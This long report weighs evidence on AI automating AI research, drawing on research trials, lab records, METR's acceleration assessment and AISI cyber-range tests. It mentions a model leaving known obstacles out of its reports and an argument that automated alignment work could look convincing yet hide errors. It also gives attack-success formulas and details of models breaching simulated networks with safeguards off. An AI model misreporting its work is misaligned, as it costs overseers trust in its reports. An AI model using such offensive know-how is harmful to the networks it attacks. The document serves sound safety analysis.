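The reasons for the rejections are stronger evidence than the number of rejections, because the same mistakes appeared in both projects. They appeared again when Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Sol found a real dataset to work with, which the first agent had mostly failed to do. But it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, largely on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The first agent had spent too little and Sol spent too fast, so their shared weakness may be in planning a project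 rather than in either model's habits.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the researchers who ran the trial acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. These are sources of bias, but they don't explain why the AI reviewers also complained about the hand-picked data.

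The trial also required a paper at the end, and an agent allowed to report "no result yet" might not have argued that the problem was insoluble. More time alone would probably not have helped, since the agents left much of their budget unused, but a better model might have. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Developers have since released several stronger models.

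### METR's tests of judgment

Kirgis and colleagues supplied the research questions, so their trial doesn't show whether an agent can find a good one. One task in METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, comes closer to testing this. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. To do this well, a model has to decide what is worth measuring and how to measure it, which covers the first two stages of research.

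Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's report gives two accounts of the outcome that seem to differ. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a standard that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard and METR would only want to use evaluations well above it. That is the most natural reading, but the summary doesn't define the bar, so "borderline useful" would be a risky paraphrase.

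In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Judging an argument is close to interpreting an experiment, because calculation can't settle either one. The comparison would be more relevant to AI research if it used arguments about experimental results, since people who are good at philosophy aren't always good at spotting a flawed experiment, and the same could be true of models.

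Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. A skilled person has to read each design, and two skilled people may disagree. The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is an encouraging sign for the models, but it therefore doesn't justify a straight-line extrapolation like the one METR makes for task lengths.

### Ten problems that a benchmark could score

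The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. An alignment failure is behaviour the developer didn't want, such as deceiving users, telling them what they want to hear, or giving in to prompts meant to get around the model's rules. The researchers picked ten failures that public benchmarks can already measure. Agents then proposed training methods and data to reduce each one while leaving the model's general abilities largely intact.

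The best methods the agents found reduced the failures significantly. They also worked on a held-back benchmark, in longer conversations that probed the model's behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so they did more than raise one score.

For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help, and the paper suggests that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on this kind of problem.

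The comparison favors the agents, because the paper sets the best of their methods against one-shot methods from people. If the agents had tried 280 methods that were no better, on average, than the people's 28, the best of the 308 would still have come from an agent ten times out of eleven. The result therefore isn't evidence that the agents have better judgment, though this wouldn't matter to a company that only wants a working method, since agents are good at trying hundreds of ideas.

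Before the agents started, people had also done the most open-ended part of the work, which was to notice that models flatter their users, decide that this was a problem and build a test for it. The agents designed, built and ran the experiments, and used the benchmarks to see which ones had worked. In the shadow evaluations, an agent had to judge for itself whether its experiments had worked.

### A proof that a computer could check

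The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the most impressive research result that an AI system has contributed to, but it is not a controlled trial, because nobody else attempted the problem under the same conditions.

According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the search for about six weeks while Claude proposed and developed the mathematical arguments. The argument uses a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length. He admits to a limited command of some of the mathematics, so Claude must have done more than carry out his instructions. But this account of who did what comes from an Anthropic employee, and a full record of the work would be better evidence.

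The result has had much more scrutiny. Checking every step in Lean doesn't show whether the final statement is the one mathematicians care about, so the Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate tools to compare it with the definition of the Riemann Hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the statement matched the definition exactly. It adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

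There remained a small chance that the checking software itself was faulty. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities therefore ran the proof through several checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. They also worked from an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.

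The verified result includes the generalised hypothesis for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture. The certificate of 21 November applies to the original files, not to the much shorter version that Anthropic produced afterwards. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

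Mowshowitz reports that more proofs have followed, including some from Google. They need the same checks before they can count for as much.

The last stage lags behind. Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof, and mathematicians are still turning it into explanations that specialists can follow. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a first draft of one such explanation. This lag would be a much bigger problem in most sciences, where people accept a result largely because they can follow how somebody reached it.

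### Why judgment might lag

The table places the trials on the list of stages.

| Trial | Stages the AI handled | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unpublished questions | Everything after the question | Review by the original authors | Both papers rejected |
| New AI evaluations | Question and design | Grades from METR's staff | None useful, newest models borderline |
| Philosophical arguments | Closest to interpretation | Comparison with people | Worse than people |
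| Ten alignment failures | Design, building and running | Benchmarks | Better than the human methods |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Much of the design, most of the proof | Proof checkers | Certified correct |

The AI systems did best in the last two rows, where software measured success. The usual explanation is again that reinforcement learning works best with automatic checks. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as when choosing a new research direction.

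Programs can be tested much faster than research directions. If a program's tests take a minute, one computer can grade 1,440 attempts a day. A research direction might take six months to produce results, and even then it is unclear whether it was a good choice, because good ideas sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes succeed by luck. If good judgment raises the share of successful projects from 20% to 30%, the standard formula for comparing two proportions shows that you would need about 300 projects chosen with good judgment and 300 chosen without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No laboratory can run that many six-month projects to produce one training signal.

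Slow feedback also makes mistakes harder to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this argument about a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make their successors safe. Much of that research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so the finished work could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe system. The shadow evaluations indirectly support this worry. Nguyen could see the leap in the agent's reasoning because he had already spent months on the question, but no reviewer would have that background on a new question.

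Some of the pattern may come from how people test AI. Naam points out that benchmarks favour tasks with a mechanical test of success, so most of the reported successes, like most of the training, come from easily checked work. Feedback also can't fully explain the pattern. In OpenAI's records, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to serve models to customers, although code is usually easy to test.

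Others expect judgment to improve with general ability, even without special training. Human researchers also get very little feedback on their choice of questions. They learn mostly by reading, talking to colleagues and watching what their supervisors reject, and much of that experience exists as text that a model can learn from. The trials give this view some support. Newer models design better evaluations than those of a year ago. In the shadow evaluations, practice runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning turned off produced much worse papers than the main runs, so the additional reasoning improved the research, though not enough to make it good.

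AI reviewers might also supply some of the missing feedback. If a model can recognise weak research better than it can produce strong research, its reviews could serve as the score in reinforcement learning. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations repeatedly rejected papers that deserved it, which is promising, but Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The reviews were also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Adding some excellent unpublished papers to the test would show whether such a reviewer can tell good research from bad.

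The planned follow-up trials, with more papers and newer models, should help decide between these views. If feedback is the main obstacle, newer agents will be still better at engineering, but the original authors will keep rejecting their papers. If judgment improves with general ability, the papers' grades should rise too.

AI could speed up its own development even if the grades don't rise. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research and how much comes from raising a score that somebody has already chosen. The automated alignment researchers were very good at raising a chosen score. A laboratory with many such agents would still need people to choose the scores, but it might need only a few.

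## What the laboratories' own records show about automated research

Controlled trials follow a few projects closely, while an AI company can examine every research job its staff give to agents. OpenAI reported in November that its agents finish nearly half of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, concludes from similar records that agents are dependable only on jobs of a few minutes. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an agent that often fails can still save its user a lot of time.

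### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

In October, OpenAI's agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table gives the rates for five kinds of job, including two from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

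| Job | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

The broader categories in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* follow the same pattern. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks. They do best at monitoring and explaining, and worst at building things that other people's work will depend on. Serving code probably has to fit into a large system that the agent can only partly see.

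#### How OpenAI counts a success

In September, OpenAI published the first data series, covering January to July, and described its method. An AI classifier reviews agents' work sessions and judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI sorts the tasks by difficulty, based on the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any point on the graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

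Leaving out uncertain cases could shift the result in either direction. Suppose that in 100 sessions the agent clearly succeeds 40 times and clearly fails 47 times, and the classifier can't decide about the other 13. The published rate would be 46%. The true rate would be 40% if all 13 had failed and 53% if all had succeeded. The uncertain cases also probably include the open-ended work where research judgment matters most.

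OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed what they delegate to agents, which could raise the agents' average success rate even if they had not improved. For example, an agent that always succeeded at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving code jobs would average 36% if monitoring made up a fifth of its work and 52% if it made up half. But in September, OpenAI reported that its staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, so the agents may have improved more than their average suggests.

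In the earlier series, success rates generally rose at several task lengths, but people often had to intervene, including at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam notes that OpenAI updated its methodology for the November report, so the two series don't form a single trend.

Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition requires only that the system "can" do such tasks, an agent that sometimes completes a three-day task meets it, even if it fails most of the tasks that take a person one afternoon.

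### Who supplied the ideas

People supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, although models helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers on post-training and safety monitoring named only human ideas for both models.

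These interviews are a poor basis for percentages, because the researchers were judging their own contributions and an idea that works only after someone else changes it has no single author. Still, the difference between the two models, released two and a half months apart, is the kind of change you would expect to see first if agents were beginning to contribute ideas.

OpenAI's records of agent use also suggest that people make most of the decisions. In September, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that agents produced. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence, because a decision to abandon an experiment takes one sentence, while the code for the experiment may take thousands of lines.

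Staff told OpenAI that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that needs close review before anyone runs it at scale. But one researcher had no confidence that people would keep having better ideas than agents for long.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

OpenAI wrote its own account, whereas Anthropic let an outside organisation, METR, carry out an assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

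Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on agents, staff surveys and records of how efficient the training methods had become. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR calculated that Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

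The result depends on the models and the method, as the table shows.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in its document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

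METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that with the released models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Much of the case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on models that outsiders can't test.

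The figure across all developers is lower, at 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's speed came from catching up with the leaders, which could be easier than extending the lead. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR also cautions that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

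According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration, so its interpretation of the data is less likely to be biased towards that result.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 7.2 of the nine extra points and other causes for 1.8, so AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.72. For AI alone to double the pace, the total acceleration would have to be a factor of at least 2.25, which is well inside METR's confidence interval.

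METR is confident that training compute did not grow any faster than before, and so did not cause the acceleration. It is less certain about what did, but thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since then.

AI contributes mostly by helping human researchers. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR's view: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

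According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that increases in spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and the compute for small experiments.

The two explanations also overlap, because agents cost money. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, although OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers would. If a laboratory spends that much on agents and progresses faster, an economist could reasonably credit the spending and METR the AI. To separate the two explanations, you would need to know how much the laboratory would have achieved by spending the same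 money on people or more experiments.

#### Whether something will slow it down

METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

OpenAI expects that as agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do will fill more of the researchers' time and limit the overall pace. Compute may also become a tighter limit, and demand for it is already high. In August, new security rules for Astra cut the number of processors working on that class of model by 59.2% in a week, within the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, so more agents proposing experiments would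 not help much without more processors to run them.

### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement still allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to state whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

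The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can follow the calculation behind the figure of 1.9, although they can't test the unreleased models themselves. They can't check the 80% in the same way, because that judgement draws on internal records of what produced each improvement. Nor can they check METR's view of the bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Outsiders therefore have to take more on trust for these last two conclusions, which matter most for predicting the next year.

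McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, but outsiders can't tell whether each deletion served it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A doubled pace might attract investors and alarm regulators, so it is hard to guess whether the company would have wanted the public version to overstate or understate the pace.

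NDTV also reports disagreement and uncertainty within METR, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the estimate of a doubling to most of those who worked on the assessment. If specialists with full access to the evidence still disagreed, publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

An earlier case shows why the access was still useful. In a document published in August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR was able to read, gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

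The public sentence was defensible, but it did not show how close the estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Naam uses the same kind of records to estimate the longest tasks on which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Google's data, published with the release of Gemini 4 Argon, cover only one period, so they can't show a trend.

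Both figures are far below the horizons projected from METR's benchmark, which Naam calculates are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. METR had expected some of this gap, because experts on a system can be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers it timed. If the full factor of ten applies, the projection is still about 3.3 times too long for OpenAI's work. That is less than two doublings, or a lag of about seven months at four months per doubling.

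Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the projections from June to October. OpenAI's published rates give some support to this. The table shows the results of fitting METR's S-shaped curve to the two rates for each month, treating the ranges as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Length at which half of tasks succeed | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
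| Length at which 80% succeed | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Naam's conclusion that progress is slow therefore depends on requiring the agent to work reliably. The same records show rapid progress if it only has to succeed half the time.

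These horizons are rough estimates, because both 80% figures lie far below the shortest task in the calculation and the mix of tasks may have changed between the two months. Badly specified tasks would also lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one, just as a few impossible tasks could explain Claude Opus 4.5's poor result on METR's benchmark. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but nobody can tell from success rates alone how many tasks were impossible.

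### Why unreliable agents can still save time

Naam's figures describe how long an agent can safely be left alone, while METR's describe how much faster a company works when people use agents and check the agents' work. A company can work much faster with agents even if it can't safely leave them alone for long.

Suppose you have a task that would take you three hours. You spend five minutes explaining it to an agent and 15 minutes checking the result. If the agent has failed, you do the whole task yourself. With OpenAI's October success rate of 46%, your average time is

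5 + 15 + (0.54 × 180) ≈ 117 minutes

You finish about 1.5 times as fast, even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds. In this example, delegating saves time whenever the agent's success rate is above 11%.

The time saved depends heavily on how long checking takes. If it takes an hour instead of 15 minutes, you finish only 1.1 times as fast. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need a lot of correction. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Such omissions make every check slower, even if the agent succeeds more often.

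The example also leaves out some of the benefit. A failed attempt may contain most of a solution and may need only a short correction. Researchers can do something else while an agent works, or run several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents simultaneously at peak times. Agents also do some work that would not have been done otherwise, such as a minor experiment that no one would have spent a day on.

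Speeding up one kind of task still has a limited effect on the whole job. If tasks like the one in the example fill half of your week and the rest take as long as before, you finish the week's work only about 1.2 times as fast. To double a company's pace, agents would have to help with nearly everything, or speed up some parts of the work by much more than this.

### Felt speed and measured output

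Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR estimates. In informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't produce an equal gain for the company.

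People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, they believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to distrust such polls.

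Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that the trial has become difficult to repeat because many programmers now refuse to work without AI, so METR can't form a proper comparison group. METR believes that productivity is improving but no longer trusts this design to measure it. More formal surveys don't solve the problem either. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

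OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without them, the agents raise each person's output by a factor of at least 1.7. This estimate is too high if teams would give up their least productive members first, and the trade was hypothetical. Still, people seem to give more sober answers when asked what they would give up than when asked how fast they feel they work.

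The amount of code merged can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR infers that coding agents alone had made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times as much code represents only four times as much work. Some of his colleagues disagree with his calculation.

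OpenAI's records are similarly ambiguous. In August, its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had more compute. The fall in demand for technical help is harder to explain away. Researchers now post fewer requests for it in one of the main internal channels, and attendance has fallen at several teams' support sessions. One of those teams has stopped the sessions to work on other improvements.

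The table compares these measures with the growth in the models' capabilities. OpenAI's index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024.

| Measure | Company | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity that staff report | Anthropic | 12 times |
| Agent working time per researcher, May to October | OpenAI | 11 times |
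| Code merged per day | Anthropic | 8 times |
| Pace of capability growth | Anthropic | 1.9 times |
| Pace of capability growth, compared with Epoch AI's trend | OpenAI | 1.2 times |

The gains are smaller for measures closer to the finished product. You would expect this if agents greatly speed up some steps while others continue at their old pace. The last row is the least certain, because OpenAI's models score higher on its own version of the index than on the original. The rows also cover different periods and companies, so they don't measure successive stages of the same work.

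Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to Infobae, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share was 26% in August. In its September post on the index, Anthropic put February's share below 1% and acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. None of the tasks measured ran without human supervision.

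If Claude took over all of that 26% of the work and everything else stayed the same, people could finish the remaining 74% in 74% of the time. The company would then be about 35% faster, rather than 26%. Supervising Claude reduces this gain, while Claude's help with the rest of the work adds to it.

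## Evidence on danger from security tests, incidents and a biology trial

An unreliable agent can speed up research because people check its work and throw away the failures. A criminal can likewise launch many attacks and ignore the ones that fail. If an agent has a 30% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 97%. But if the first failure leads to an arrest, the chance stays at 30%.

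Most cases lie somewhere in between. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole effort, for example because the defenders notice it and shut the attacker out. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table gives this probability for three agents, assuming that p and d stay the same from one attempt to the next.

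| Chance that a failure ends the effort | Agent succeeds 1% of the time | 30% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 9% | 81% | 99% |
| 50% | 2% | 46% | 95% |
| 100% | 1% | 30% | 90% |

In the top row, where failed attempts have no consequences, an agent's unreliability does not protect defenders. Detection helps a lot against the weakest agent but very little against the strongest, so defenders who rely on catching failed attempts lose protection as agents become more reliable.

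### Simulated attacks on company networks

The best measurements of p come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished in six of ten attempts.

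Three extra successes in ten could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their combined nine successes about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never done. A small improvement at each step can also double the completion rate. If all 32 steps must succeed and they are independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% raises the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

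An attacker can also use more computing power on each attempt. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing power used improved performance by about the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau.

No one defended either range. The models started with access to the network, and setting off an alert had no consequences, so d was zero. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

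#### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The earlier ranges contained a deliberate weak path, but Zero Energy has "no intentionally planted route to compromise", according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

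| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. Still, inconsistency clearly doesn't limit either Astra model on this task.

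A lack of research judgment didn't stop the models either. Help Net Security reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Researchers do much of the same work, but here AISI had supplied the goal, and a model could check whether it had reached that goal. Attackers often have goals like this, so an agent that is poor at choosing research questions may still be very good at breaking into a network.

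Constantin reports that AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, or if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

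#### How a defended network differs

Zero Energy had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse such requests. It had also turned off one group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but did not give them any login details.

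Other differences could make a real network easier to attack. Zero Energy had no staff who might fall for a fraudulent email and no forgotten old machines. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on and which could make an attack easier or harder.

AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities in the simulation, because a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the agent could improve the results. However, the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against an organisation whose security team is watching for attacks.

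Evidence on whether the models can avoid such a team is more limited and less alarming. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, against 51% for Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's later result shows that targets described as "hardened" vary widely, but it doesn't contradict the evasion score, because nobody in Zero Energy was looking for the intruder. If the evasion score is a fair guide, the newer models have raised p much more than they have lowered d.

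Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, draws a similar distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He says the test does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds.

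Safeguards protect only as long as attackers can't get an equally capable model without them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. Haigh estimates that downloadable models are four to six months behind the frontier in cyber capability. In 2025, AISI found a lag of six to ten months.

Agents have also become dependable on shorter security tasks. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The newer Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and those take experts between eight and 12 hours. Six tasks are far too few to show where its reliability would start to fall. Naam's estimate for OpenAI's own research work was much shorter, at 16 minutes, probably because success is easier to recognise in the security tasks.

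### Attacks on real organisations

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", harnesses originally built for authorised security testing. The NCSC describes them as fast, cheap to run, exhaustive in their searches and quick to learn from failure. Frozen weights hardly hinder this learning, because the agent can read the result of a failed attempt in its context window before it makes the next one.

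These agents exploit familiar weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new ability. They are also noisy, so an organisation with good monitoring can detect them easily, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. But an attacker who tries 10,000 organisations and is blocked by 9,990 still gets into the other ten, so detection doesn't necessarily end the campaign.

Defenders can make an agent's repeated attempts less effective. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* summarises the NCSC's advice, which includes limiting how many requests an account can make. The NCSC also recommends decoys that no legitimate user would touch, which waste the agent's attempts and alert the defender, and uninformative error messages, which remove feedback the agent would use to plan its next attempt.

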